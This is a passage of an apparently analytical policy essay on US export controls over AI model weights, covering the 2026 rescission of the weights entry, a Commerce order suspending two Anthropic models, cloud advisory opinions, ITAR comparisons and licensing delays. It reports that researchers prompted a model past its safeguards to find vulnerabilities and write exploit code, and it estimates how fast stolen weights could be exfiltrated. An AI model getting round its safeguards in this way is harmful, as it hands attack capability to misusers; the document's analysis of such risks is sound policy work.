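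BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The published plan for that rule was to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule, so it was unclear whether the entry on weights would survive. That June, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models by sending the company a letter.

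The rescission took effect on 19 November 2026, when BIS published it in a rule. Most of that rule concerns the remote use of advanced chips, and BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), doesn't mention weights. But the rule also removed 4E091. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the entry among the deletions, along with the provision on foreign-made weights and the Artificial Intelligence Authorization exception.

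Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a second law firm's account, confirms that the entry is gone. It adds that BIS rescinded only "most of" the Diffusion Rule. BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips, neither of which controls weights. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so it could still revise the new rule.

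### What control remains

The weights of a closed, general-purpose model are now most plausibly EAR99, because they match no entry on the Commerce Control List. An American lab can usually send such weights to Britain, or show them to a foreign employee, without a licence. It still needs a licence for some embargoed destinations, many recipients on government blacklists, and prohibited uses such as a weapons programme. Weights trained for a listed military or technical purpose may fall under another entry or under the ITAR. Published weights remain outside the EAR. Training a model on American chips no longer, by itself, requires a French company to get American permission.

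A lab that wants more certainty can ask BIS to classify a particular model. BIS can also require a company by letter to get a licence for specified transactions, even if the item matches no entry. If the letter covers releases to foreign employees, the question of whether weights are technology arises again, because the EAR no longer have an entry that lists them as technology.

### Other ways to list weights

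BIS could write another ordinary entry. Export-control rules are exempt from the usual requirement to seek public comment first, so BIS could put the entry into force immediately, as it did with 4E091. It would have to choose a threshold again and decide how to treat open models, and it would probably face free-speech objections to requiring export licenses for weights.

BIS can use a temporary category, 0Y521, for items it thinks it should control but that no entry yet describes. The Y stands for the product group, so weights would be 0D521 as software or 0E521 as technology. To list an item, the Commerce Department needs the agreement of the Defense and State departments. It must also find that the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies the control. The listing lasts a year. BIS can extend it twice, by a year each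 time, if the government has proposed a matching control to one of the international groups that coordinate export rules. Any further extension requires a specific finding by the under secretary.

BIS used this category in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images. That software had a single function, which made it much easier to define than a general-purpose model. The category is also awkward for allies because its standard licence requirement covers every country except Canada, so the British institute would need a licence unless BIS wrote an exception for it.

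The other route is section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which requires the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. This route takes longer because several departments must take part and the public must be allowed to comment. The departments have to consider whether other countries are developing the technology, how a control would affect research in the United States, and whether it would limit the technology's spread abroad. BIS named artificial intelligence as a candidate area in November 2018, when it first asked for comments on what to control.

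If BIS listed weights under section 1758, it would have to require a licence for exports to at least the embargoed countries, including those under arms embargoes. It could therefore restrict transfers to China without restricting transfers to Britain. It would be harder to show that the control would work, because Chinese companies already publish capable models. BIS could argue that the best closed models are better than any published model, but it would have to keep checking that this was still true.

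## Remote access and the June 2026 order to Anthropic

A company can let a foreigner use its model through a login while keeping the weights on its own servers. Until June 2026, American companies had good reason to believe that this was not an export. BIS had taken that view of cloud services in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering a company's questions about how the EAR apply to its business.

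### Three opinions on cloud services

The first opinion, dated 13 January 2009, answered a company that had asked about renting out computing power over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the customer, so the service is not subject to the EAR. For the same reason, the provider doesn't have to ask about a customer's nationality. But sending the customer controlled software to install is an ordinary export, and an unpublished manual on using the system may also be controlled.

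BIS added that the provider is not the exporter of whatever customers produce on its machines, because the customers get the main benefit of sending their results abroad. In January 2011 it applied similar reasoning to the provider's own staff. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), a provider needs no deemed-export licence for foreign administrators who maintain its cloud systems. Another law firm, Nixon Peabody (2011), noted that BIS had covered only a few scenarios and had left the burden of compliance on users.

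The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), came closest to the case of an AI model. It concerned a company with an online store whose customers used programs on its servers instead of downloading them. Some of the programs contained encryption that the company could not freely export to certain foreign governments. The Bureau again reasoned that no software is exported, because the foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back. It therefore again found no basis for requiring a licence, even if the user is a foreign government.

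Someone who uses a closed AI model from London is in much the same position, because the weights never leave the company's servers. Under the EAR, an American lab could therefore sell access to its models around the world without knowing who its users were.

BIS noted in 2014, however, that a cloud service might still export technology even if it exported no software. This matters more for an AI model than for most programs, because a model can write out instructions for making something. Americans also need a licence to provide any service that they know will directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or missiles in certain countries. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* warned that Treasury Department sanctions may also forbid serving a customer in a country such as Iran. And BIS based each opinion on the facts in the company's request, none of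 which involved a service like a modern AI model.

### From the executive order to the shutdown

On 2 June 2026, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI and security. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, it set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government up to 30 days to review an advanced model before release, mainly for its ability to help with cyberattacks. The order expressly created no licence or clearance requirement.

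A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. The company released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Before the launch, testers including the US government and AISI had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards.

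Mythos 5 is easy to confuse with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic gave to Glasswing partners in April. HSF Kramer, for example, calls the April model "Mythos 5". The difference matters because the government's order named only the two June models, and Anthropic said access to its other models would continue.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, in a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It was an "is-informed" letter, which binds one company without a published rule. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq, Anthropic needed a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, including to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign staff in California and, by its terms, AISI, which had just helped to test one of the models.

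HSF Kramer reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the department had not ordered a general shutdown. The public learned of the order from Anthropic that day, and Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

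### How access came back

In a second letter, sent on 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners included more than 100 American institutions, among them major companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026).

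The second letter did not exempt Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. A foreign engineer at Anthropic could now work with Mythos 5 but still needed a licence to use Fable 5, the safer version of the same model. This is easier to understand if the government was worried about who could reach the model, because Mythos 5 had a short list of known users, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

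On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the requirement for both models after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, prompt notice of serious weaknesses in its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. It had also trained a new filter to block the technique that had prompted the order. Anthropic says the filter stops that technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

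| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved American organisations, including their foreign staff |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved American organisations, with wider access still under discussion |

The export licence requirement ended for both models on 30 June, but Mythos 5 had never been a public product, and Anthropic had restored it only for a set of American organisations. Anthropic's announcements that the export controls on both models were gone and, a day later, that access to both was restored are therefore consistent with the National Law Review's statement in July that Mythos 5 "remains limited to approved U.S. institutions". The company said it was still coordinating with the government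 on access for other partners, American and international. A foreign partner without Mythos 5 in July was waiting for Anthropic and the government to agree, and no longer for an export licence.

### The security case and Anthropic's reply

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, so anyone who got past all of them would have a tool that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders.

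The government was particularly concerned about military-intelligence users in China and Russia, according to *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. An intelligence service that learned of such a technique could use it immediately, and Anthropic might not notice until afterwards, which is a reason to act before the evidence is complete. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the restrictions were based on national security concerns, according to MLex's *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*.

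Anthropic replied that the government had overestimated the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order, the company said that a demonstration of the technique it had reviewed turned up a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic later tried to reproduce the one exploit with other models, and every model it tested succeeded, including its own older Claude Haiku 4.5. No tester had found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

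The company also argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that recalling every model with a narrow weakness would stop almost all new releases by leading developers. Anthropic objected to the procedure as well, because the letter contained no details of the security concern and officials had offered only verbal evidence. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

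The two sides' accounts of the technique are hard to reconcile. Mondaq, drawing on press reports, describes a bypass that gave access to the model's unrestricted cyber abilities, including finding previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic describes routine defensive work. It names the models it compared, which makes its tests fairly specific, but it had an obvious interest in the result. It also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is awkward for the government because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order. But it doesn't show that the order was unreasonable on 12 June, when officials had a worrying report and may not have had time to check it.

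Even if the danger was real, restricting access by nationality was a poor way to address it. A jailbreak works as well for a criminal in Ohio as for an intelligence officer in Moscow, but the order required no licence to serve the criminal. One explanation is that the government used export law because it was the compulsory power available, since compliance with the executive order issued ten days earlier was voluntary. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for when to use it.

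### The two legal grounds

The Commerce Department cited two provisions in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that specific exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries.

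Section 4817 is the U.S. Code's number for section 1758, the slow route for listing emerging technologies. An interim control is much faster, but it still has to apply to a technology. The statute defines technology as information "necessary" for developing, producing or using something else. Mondaq points out that the department did not identify what Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were necessary for. The same problem arises with the weights of any general-purpose model.

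There is also a procedural objection. BIS named AI as a candidate area in 2018, but naming a field is much less specific than identifying a particular model as an essential technology. According to the National Law Review, nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so the public could not comment on the order there. The government could answer that interim controls exist because the full process is too slow for emergencies. No court has decided whether that would justify skipping the process for a model already on sale.

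Section 744.22(b) avoids the first of these problems because it applies to any item subject to the EAR, whether or not the item is listed. Mondaq also accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing a risk from foreign military intelligence.

The difficulty is the order's breadth. The provision concerns a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the department applied it to every foreign person, including British civil servants. Mondaq calls this unprecedented. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, adds that the department did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

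The best defence of the order is probably that a narrower one would not have worked. If Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were Chinese, someone in Beijing could have opened an account through a friend in Toronto. But they could just as well have used a friend in Chicago, whom the order did not cover. This defence would also justify a worldwide control on almost any online service that a foreign military might want to use.

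### Whether using a model is an export

Under either provision, the department could require a licence only for an export, a reexport or a transfer. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the letter covered both "sending or taking" a model out of the country and releasing it to a foreign national. A customer who asks Fable 5 a question does not obviously cause either. The customer never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS stated in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, because it reveals nothing. Its three cloud opinions were still on its website when BIS sent the letter.

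A licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights would be much easier for the department to defend than one for the public. The essay regards direct access to weights as probably a release of technology, although the EAR have never clearly classified weights.

For ordinary users, the government might point to "distillation", which means training one model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic has itself complained that foreign labs, including DeepSeek, copy its models' abilities this way. The government could argue that if users can extract what makes a model valuable, giving them access amounts to releasing it.

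The essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering object code. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a compiled program, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing a compiled program a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make granting a login one. The comparison is persuasive but not conclusive, because BIS's regulations exclude object code explicitly, and BIS has never written a similar exclusion for a model's answers.

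Rozenshtein has suggested a different theory, in which a model's individual answers are the technology. If a model explains how to make a controlled item, the user has received that explanation, and BIS left room for this theory in 2014 when it said that a cloud service might export technology. But the department's letter named the models, not particular answers, and most of what people ask a general-purpose model has nothing to do with controlled items. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the government's legal authority plausible and the facts murky.

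Anthropic might also have argued that the EAR did not cover Fable 5 at all, because they exclude software that is widely available to the public. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this argument plausible. However, it is hard to reconcile with the argument that customers receive no software, since the hundreds of millions of people who could use Fable 5 could not get a copy of it.

The government might instead have tried sanctions law. The Treasury Department can restrict services as well as goods, and its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. But the emergency-powers statute behind those sanctions protects the exchange of "informational materials", which could include a model's answers. Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

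### The lawsuit

Anthropic chose to negotiate, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, an American company that builds litigation tools and has employees in Canada, filed its complaint in federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The company asked the court to cancel the order and stop the government from enforcing it.

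In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it described as integral to building and running its platform. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's main argument, that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were protected informational materials.

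The case ended without a ruling on any of this. Legion dropped it after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that companies building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". The government can still send a similar letter to another developer, and that developer could make the same arguments against it.

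### Congress and the rule on renting chips

Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The bill was still pending when Mayer Brown published its analysis of the June letters, and the firm treats the bill as evidence that BIS does not already have this power. This inference is reasonable but limited, because legislators sometimes propose bills to clarify a power that an agency already claims. If the bill became law, BIS would still have to decide which models and which users need a licence.

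In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made a more careful claim of authority over remote use, this time of chips. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips could rent time on them in another country's data centres. BIS said its new rule would stop companies from using such arrangements to get around existing restrictions.

The rule is section 744.24 of the EAR. According to Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP), a measure of the chips' combined computing power.

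This licence requirement attaches to shipments of chips, as an ordinary export control does, but BIS also applies it when no chips are shipped. If a data centre in Malaysia already has the chips and starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". In these cases, BIS is claiming power over a customer's access even though the customer never receives a chip.

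This claim is narrower than the one in the June letter, because the rule covers chips and depends on where a customer's company is based. A Chinese citizen who works for a British company does not trigger it, and a data centre does not have to check anyone's citizenship.

### Checking nationality on a consumer service

An online service usually has a customer's email address, payment details and approximate location, none of which establishes nationality. A British engineer living in Texas without a green card is a foreign person, though she may have a Texan address and an American bank card, while her Chinese neighbour with a green card is not. To tell them apart, Anthropic would have needed to check passports and immigration papers, and confirm that the person who supplied them was the one using the account. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

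Business customers are harder still, because the developer often deals with a company and never sees the individual user. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a nationality rule can apply to a model built into a sales tool, a coding program or an automated agent. An American firm could therefore give a foreign employee access unintentionally, for instance if its software automatically switched to the newest model. The law firm advises companies to find every system that can call a restricted model and work out which foreign employees and contractors can use it, directly or indirectly.

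Some of the disruption came from the 90-minute deadline, which was too short for any company to check that many people. With several months, Anthropic could have asked for documents, as banks do when someone opens an account. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the episode to say that it may collect information on citizenship and nationality. Even with more time, honest customers would have had to hand over sensitive papers, which some would have lacked, and a foreign intelligence service could still have borrowed or bought an American's account.

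Allies had a particular reason to object because the order treated their citizens no better than those of rival states. The National Law Review reports that at the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that an American ability to "turn off the switch" overnight would harm both the economies that build on American AI and the American AI companies.

Neither of the government's eventual solutions required Anthropic to check the nationality of individual users. The letter of 26 June approved organisations together with their foreign staff. That day, at the government's request, OpenAI similarly limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners. The settlement of 30 June relied on better safeguards for all users. A list of approved organisations could easily include a body such as AISI, which has a known address and vets its own staff, but it would not help a consumer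 service decide whether to admit someone who signs up from home.

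## How model weights differ from defence articles

If AISI received a copy of a model's weights instead of a login, someone would have to decide what could happen to that copy afterwards. The ITAR have detailed rules on this for defence articles, because the United States wants a say in who receives a missile after the first sale. General-purpose weights are not on the Munitions List, so these rules do not bind an AI lab today, but a proposal to treat frontier models like weapons implies similar rules.

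### How the ITAR follow a missile part abroad

Suppose an American company sells a missile guidance unit to the British Ministry of Defence. The unit matches a description on the Munitions List, so the company needs a licence, and its application must name the end-user, the end use and the destination. Under eCFR's *Licenses for the Export and Temporary Import of Defense Articles*, the ministry then needs the State Department's written approval before it sells the unit, gives it to someone else or uses it for a different purpose. This requirement has no end date, even though the licence expires after four years.

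The duty also covers products that contain the unit. If the ministry builds the unit into a British missile, the ministry needs American approval to sell that missile to a third country. The invoice for each physical shipment has to warn the buyer of this requirement. An exception for sales to NATO members and a few other governments does not cover sensitive missile technology.

The State Department issues no licence for classified items or "significant military equipment" until the buyer signs a non-transfer and use certificate, promising not to pass the item to anyone else or send it out of the named country. The department can require the same promise for any other defence article, including technical data, and can require the buyer's government to sign as well. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a representative of that government normally has to sign agreements involving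 classified technical data or give the same assurance in a diplomatic note.

The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks commercial exports, with visits before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. Less than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. The Defense Department monitors weapons that the government itself supplies. For the more sensitive ones, embassy staff inspect the storage site every year and count the stock by serial number, according to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025). One official told GAO that he always checked the seals on missile containers and would look for tampering if one was broken. During a count, another found some night-vision devices missing.

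The system works less well than its rules suggest. In February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking 158 possible violations, but for 76 of them its records showed neither the status nor the findings of the State Department's investigation. In one case an adversary had obtained an American anti-tank missile. The records included the missile's serial number, but the responsible official told GAO that he had not investigated. Controls on weights should therefore be compared with a system that often fails, although its failures are at least sometimes visible.

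### Counting copies

Counting stock reveals when someone has taken a guidance unit, because the unit can only be in one place. Copying a file of weights leaves the original intact, so an inspector could check the file at the British institute every year and learn nothing about how many copies exist elsewhere.

An inspector could instead check computer logs, which show who opened the weights file and how much data left the building. But a skilled thief may alter the logs, and they cover only the machines that the institute monitors. The institute therefore has to rely mostly on storing the file securely to prevent theft. The Diffusion Rule's security conditions took this approach, requiring dedicated devices and limiting outgoing data.

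Requiring consent to retransfer would work for weights if the holder is honest. An institute that passes on weights keeps its own copy, whereas a ministry that passes on a missile no longer has it, so unauthorised transfers of weights are more tempting and harder to detect. The non-transfer certificate is the easiest of the ITAR's devices to adapt because it is only a promise about the holder's conduct. AISI could sign one now, together with the British government. Such a promise from a friendly government agency provides considerable assurance, but it doesn't bind anyone who steals the weights.

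### One terabyte

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has a trillion parameters, according to a table published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. At one byte per parameter, a model of that size takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A line that carries ten billion bits a second can transfer it in about 13 minutes.

Storing each weight in two bytes instead of one would double the transfer time to 27 minutes, and sending the one-byte version over a one-gigabit line would take a little over two hours. A thief inside the building could also copy the file to a portable drive. But if the institute limits its outgoing connection to 10 megabits a second, sending the one-byte version takes more than nine days, which gives its security staff a reasonable chance of noticing.

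Recovering a stolen missile part is slow but possible. Investigators can look for one object with a known serial number, and if they get it back the thief no longer has it, although he may have photographed it or taken it apart. If they never find it, only one part is lost, and the supplier can withhold spares and repairs so that the equipment around it wears out. A thief who steals model weights may have many copies in several countries by the time anyone investigates. Each copy works as well as the original and needs no spare parts, and the developer cannot disable it remotely.

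The United States has one means of pressure that works for both defence articles and model weights, which is the threat of withholding future supply. Under American law, a government that substantially violates its agreements can lose access to future arms. GAO describes a case in which the State Department paused security assistance to a partner after an unauthorised transfer. An AI company could likewise refuse a careless institute its next model, though this would not recover weights that had already leaked. Because models go out of date so quickly, the institute would probably feel the loss sooner than an army denied its next missile.

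### Models made from other models

A rule about products that contain an American guidance unit is fairly easy to apply, because an engineer can take apart a British missile and find the unit inside. Fine-tuned weights are somewhat harder, because further training changes the numbers. The changes are often slight, though, so someone who has the original weights could compare the two files and show that one came from the other.

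Inspecting a distilled model may reveal nothing, because it needn't contain any of the original model's weights. The best evidence that it was trained on a controlled model's outputs is in its training records, which the foreign developer holds. A government could still write a rule that covers distilled models, but it would have to decide how indirect a link to the controlled model the rule should cover. Someone could train a third model on the distilled model's answers, and developers take much of their training text from the internet, which now contains a lot of writing by models. A rule that covered every such link would apply to a large part of the industry, including companies that never knew they had used a controlled model's outputs.

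### Deciding what to put on the list

The Munitions List depends on officials knowing what an item does. Engineers design a guidance unit to reach a certain accuracy and can test whether it does before export, and they won't discover a year later that it can also do something else.

Developers learn what a model can do mostly by testing it after training, and they can miss capabilities. The same weights can also become more capable when someone builds better tools around them, such as tools that let the model run code, check its own work and try again. A model that officials rightly leave off a control list in January might therefore belong on it in June.

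In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. The exploits cost roughly $1,000 each and worked on six releases of the browser. Anyone could already download the model, so adding it to a control list afterwards would not have affected the copies in circulation.

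Model weights are also harder to control because they are general-purpose. An exporter of a guidance unit can state the unit's end use in a line. The British institute could truthfully write "testing", but that would describe only one of the weights' many possible uses. If the State Department listed a whole model because it could help design missiles, the ITAR would also cover a law firm that used the model for contracts. The stated purpose would also be hard to check. GAO found in 2022 that the Defense Department's monitoring was not designed to detect unauthorised uses even of weapons. To check how weights were used, an inspector would have to read what the institute's staff typed, and the institute might reasonably refuse.

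### Remote access as a service

Giving testers a login instead of the weights avoids most of these problems, because the company still holds the only copy and can log, limit or end their use of it. After the June order, Anthropic could switch off both models for everyone at once. If customers had held the weights, the same order could have stopped the release of new copies, but existing copies would have kept running.

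The ITAR category closest to a login is a defence service, such as training or technical help, which a company provides over time and can stop providing. The EAR have no similar category for ordinary commercial services. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS pressed for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute to regulate remote use. A control written for services would suit logins much better than a wider definition of "export".

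Withdrawing a tester's login stops only future use. She keeps the answers she has already received, and a dishonest user could distil a model from them, though logs and usage limits make this easier to catch.

For an ally, the main drawback of a login is that the supplier can withdraw it, as President Macron warned in June. AISI could lose access halfway through a test because of a dispute it had no part in, whereas a copy of the weights would let it finish. R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which opposes most access restrictions, argues that the shutdown also helped Chinese developers of open models.

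### Months of advantage and months of waiting

Controls on a model's weights are most useful while rivals have nothing as good. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. After about four months, a foreign government could download a model of similar general ability, and withholding the original would achieve much less.

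The lead varies by capability. Epoch AI estimated in October that it is six to seven months in cyber, the capabilities that prompted the June order. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so the general lead could be closer to eight months than four.

Licensing takes up much of this time. BIS reported an average of 62 days for applications of every kind in 2025. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026) gives a figure from the chip industry's trade association that is closer to the British institute's situation, an average of 76 days for chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK in the first half of 2025. In the CSIS survey, exporters whose main markets did not include China reported a median of 135 days, and more than half of all respondents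 reported averages above 180.

| Time to get a licence | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of a 6.5-month lead in cyber |
|---|---|---|
| 62 days (all applications, BIS) | 51% | 31% |
| 76 days (chips for allies, industry data) | 62% | 38% |
| 135 days (exporters outside China, CSIS) | 111% | 68% |
| 180 days (more than half of CSIS respondents report longer) | 148% | 91% |

The survey figures are weak evidence because only 31 people gave substantive answers, seven of them in the group with the 135-day median, and firms with bad experiences had more reason to reply. None of the figures is for model weights, but respondents also complained of particularly long delays for deemed exports. Even at the official average, half of a four-month lead would be gone before the tester got her copy, and a planned pre-release test might not happen until after release.

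Control can still be useful when the lead is short. Four months of exclusive access to the best hacking model could be very valuable to an intelligence service, and defenders could use the same four months to fix the flaws the model would find. But with such a short lead, a delay that an arms exporter would consider a nuisance can deprive an allied tester of most of the benefit.

### Technical data and cryptography

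The opposing view is that model weights pose no new problem, since weapons law has dealt with copyable things for decades. Drawings of a guidance unit can be emailed and, as with weights, no inspector can count the copies. The ITAR still control these drawings as technical data, and a non-transfer certificate can cover them. According to the National Law Review, Blue Lantern monitors technical data and defence services as well as hardware.

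This reply is correct about copying and theft. A file of weights is larger than a file of drawings, which if anything makes it easier to protect. The reply is less convincing about what happens after a theft and about knowing what has to be protected.

| | Missile part | Missile drawings | Model weights | Login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would a stock check reveal a theft? | Yes | No | No | No, but the company can see how people use the account |
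| What does a thief need before it is useful? | A missile that it fits | A factory, materials and engineers | Enough suitable computers | Only the password, until the company closes the account |
| Can an expert tell beforehand what it does? | Yes | Yes, by reading them | Only in part, by testing | Only in part, by testing |
| Can the supplier stop its use later? | In part, by refusing spares and repairs | No | No | Yes |

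Cryptography is a closer precedent than drawings, because encryption software, like model weights, works as soon as someone has a copy. The United States kept most encryption software on the Munitions List until 1996, when President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list. Officials controlled it because strong encryption can hide an enemy's messages, but banks and ordinary businesses needed the same software. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and brought no charges.

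The 1990s encryption controls show that the government can put copyable civilian software under weapons law, regardless of how courts later ruled on whether code is speech. They also suggest that such controls will not last once good substitutes are available overseas. Weights may be easier to control than encryption was, because a competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, while recreating a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power. But officials in the 1990s could set the limit by the length of the encryption key, which they knew before export. The closest equivalent measure for weights is the amount of computation used in training, which is a much rougher guide to what a model can do.

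The argument that model weights differ from defence articles only in degree is strongest for the transfer that matters to the British tester, in which a company sends one file of weights to one government institute. Just Security argues that the ITAR and the EAR fit AI badly because their drafters had in mind "discrete transfers of static information between known parties", whereas a model keeps producing new answers for unknown users. That describes a public service like Fable 5 well, but sending weights to the institute is a discrete transfer to a known party. Consent, certificates and secure storage could all apply to it, much as they do to classified drawings.

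### After publication

None of these devices works once a developer has published the weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control at that point. Just Security reports opponents' fears that users could fine-tune a published model for harmful purposes and that its safeguards would "evaporate". The reporter Tony Peng, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, says that published weights spread around the world "in minutes", so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers.

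It is hard to dispute that published weights cannot be recalled, but the claim that rules are therefore useless is less persuasive. Tech Policy Press compares it to the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and calls for a ban on dangerous models that fail a government safety review. If the review came before publication, the inability to recall weights would be a reason to have it.

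Khawam also thinks that export controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Hardware is an obvious candidate, because a user needs at least thirteen AI chips with 80 gigabytes each to hold a one-terabyte model in fast memory, and governments can restrict chip sales. But these restrictions also only delay access. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

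Theft of the weights from the British institute might do less harm than publication, because an intelligence service that stole them would have good reason to keep them to itself. The weights might then reach only one rival, at least until that rival lost or released them. Giving a careful ally a copy still adds some risk that the weights will eventually become public.

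## American exemptions for allied states

An ally doesn't always need an individual licence, because both American regimes contain standing permissions for particular countries, governments or employees. The British institute would qualify as a recipient under several of these permissions, but they may not cover what it wants, because officials wrote them for weapons, machine parts and related technical information.

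The institute has little need for an exemption for weights today, because most weights are probably EAR99 and an American lab can usually send them to London without one. An exemption would matter if the Commerce Department listed weights again or the State Department put a model on the Munitions List. It can already matter if a test gives the institute controlled information about a weapon.

### Canada

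Section 126.5 of the ITAR lets American exporters send many unclassified defence articles to Canada without a licence. According to LegalFix's *Section 126.5*, the recipient must be a Canadian federal or provincial authority acting officially, or a "Canadian-registered person", meaning someone registered with the Canadian government to handle such goods. The item must be for use in Canada or return to the United States. A supplement to the regulations lists the weapons and data that still need a licence.

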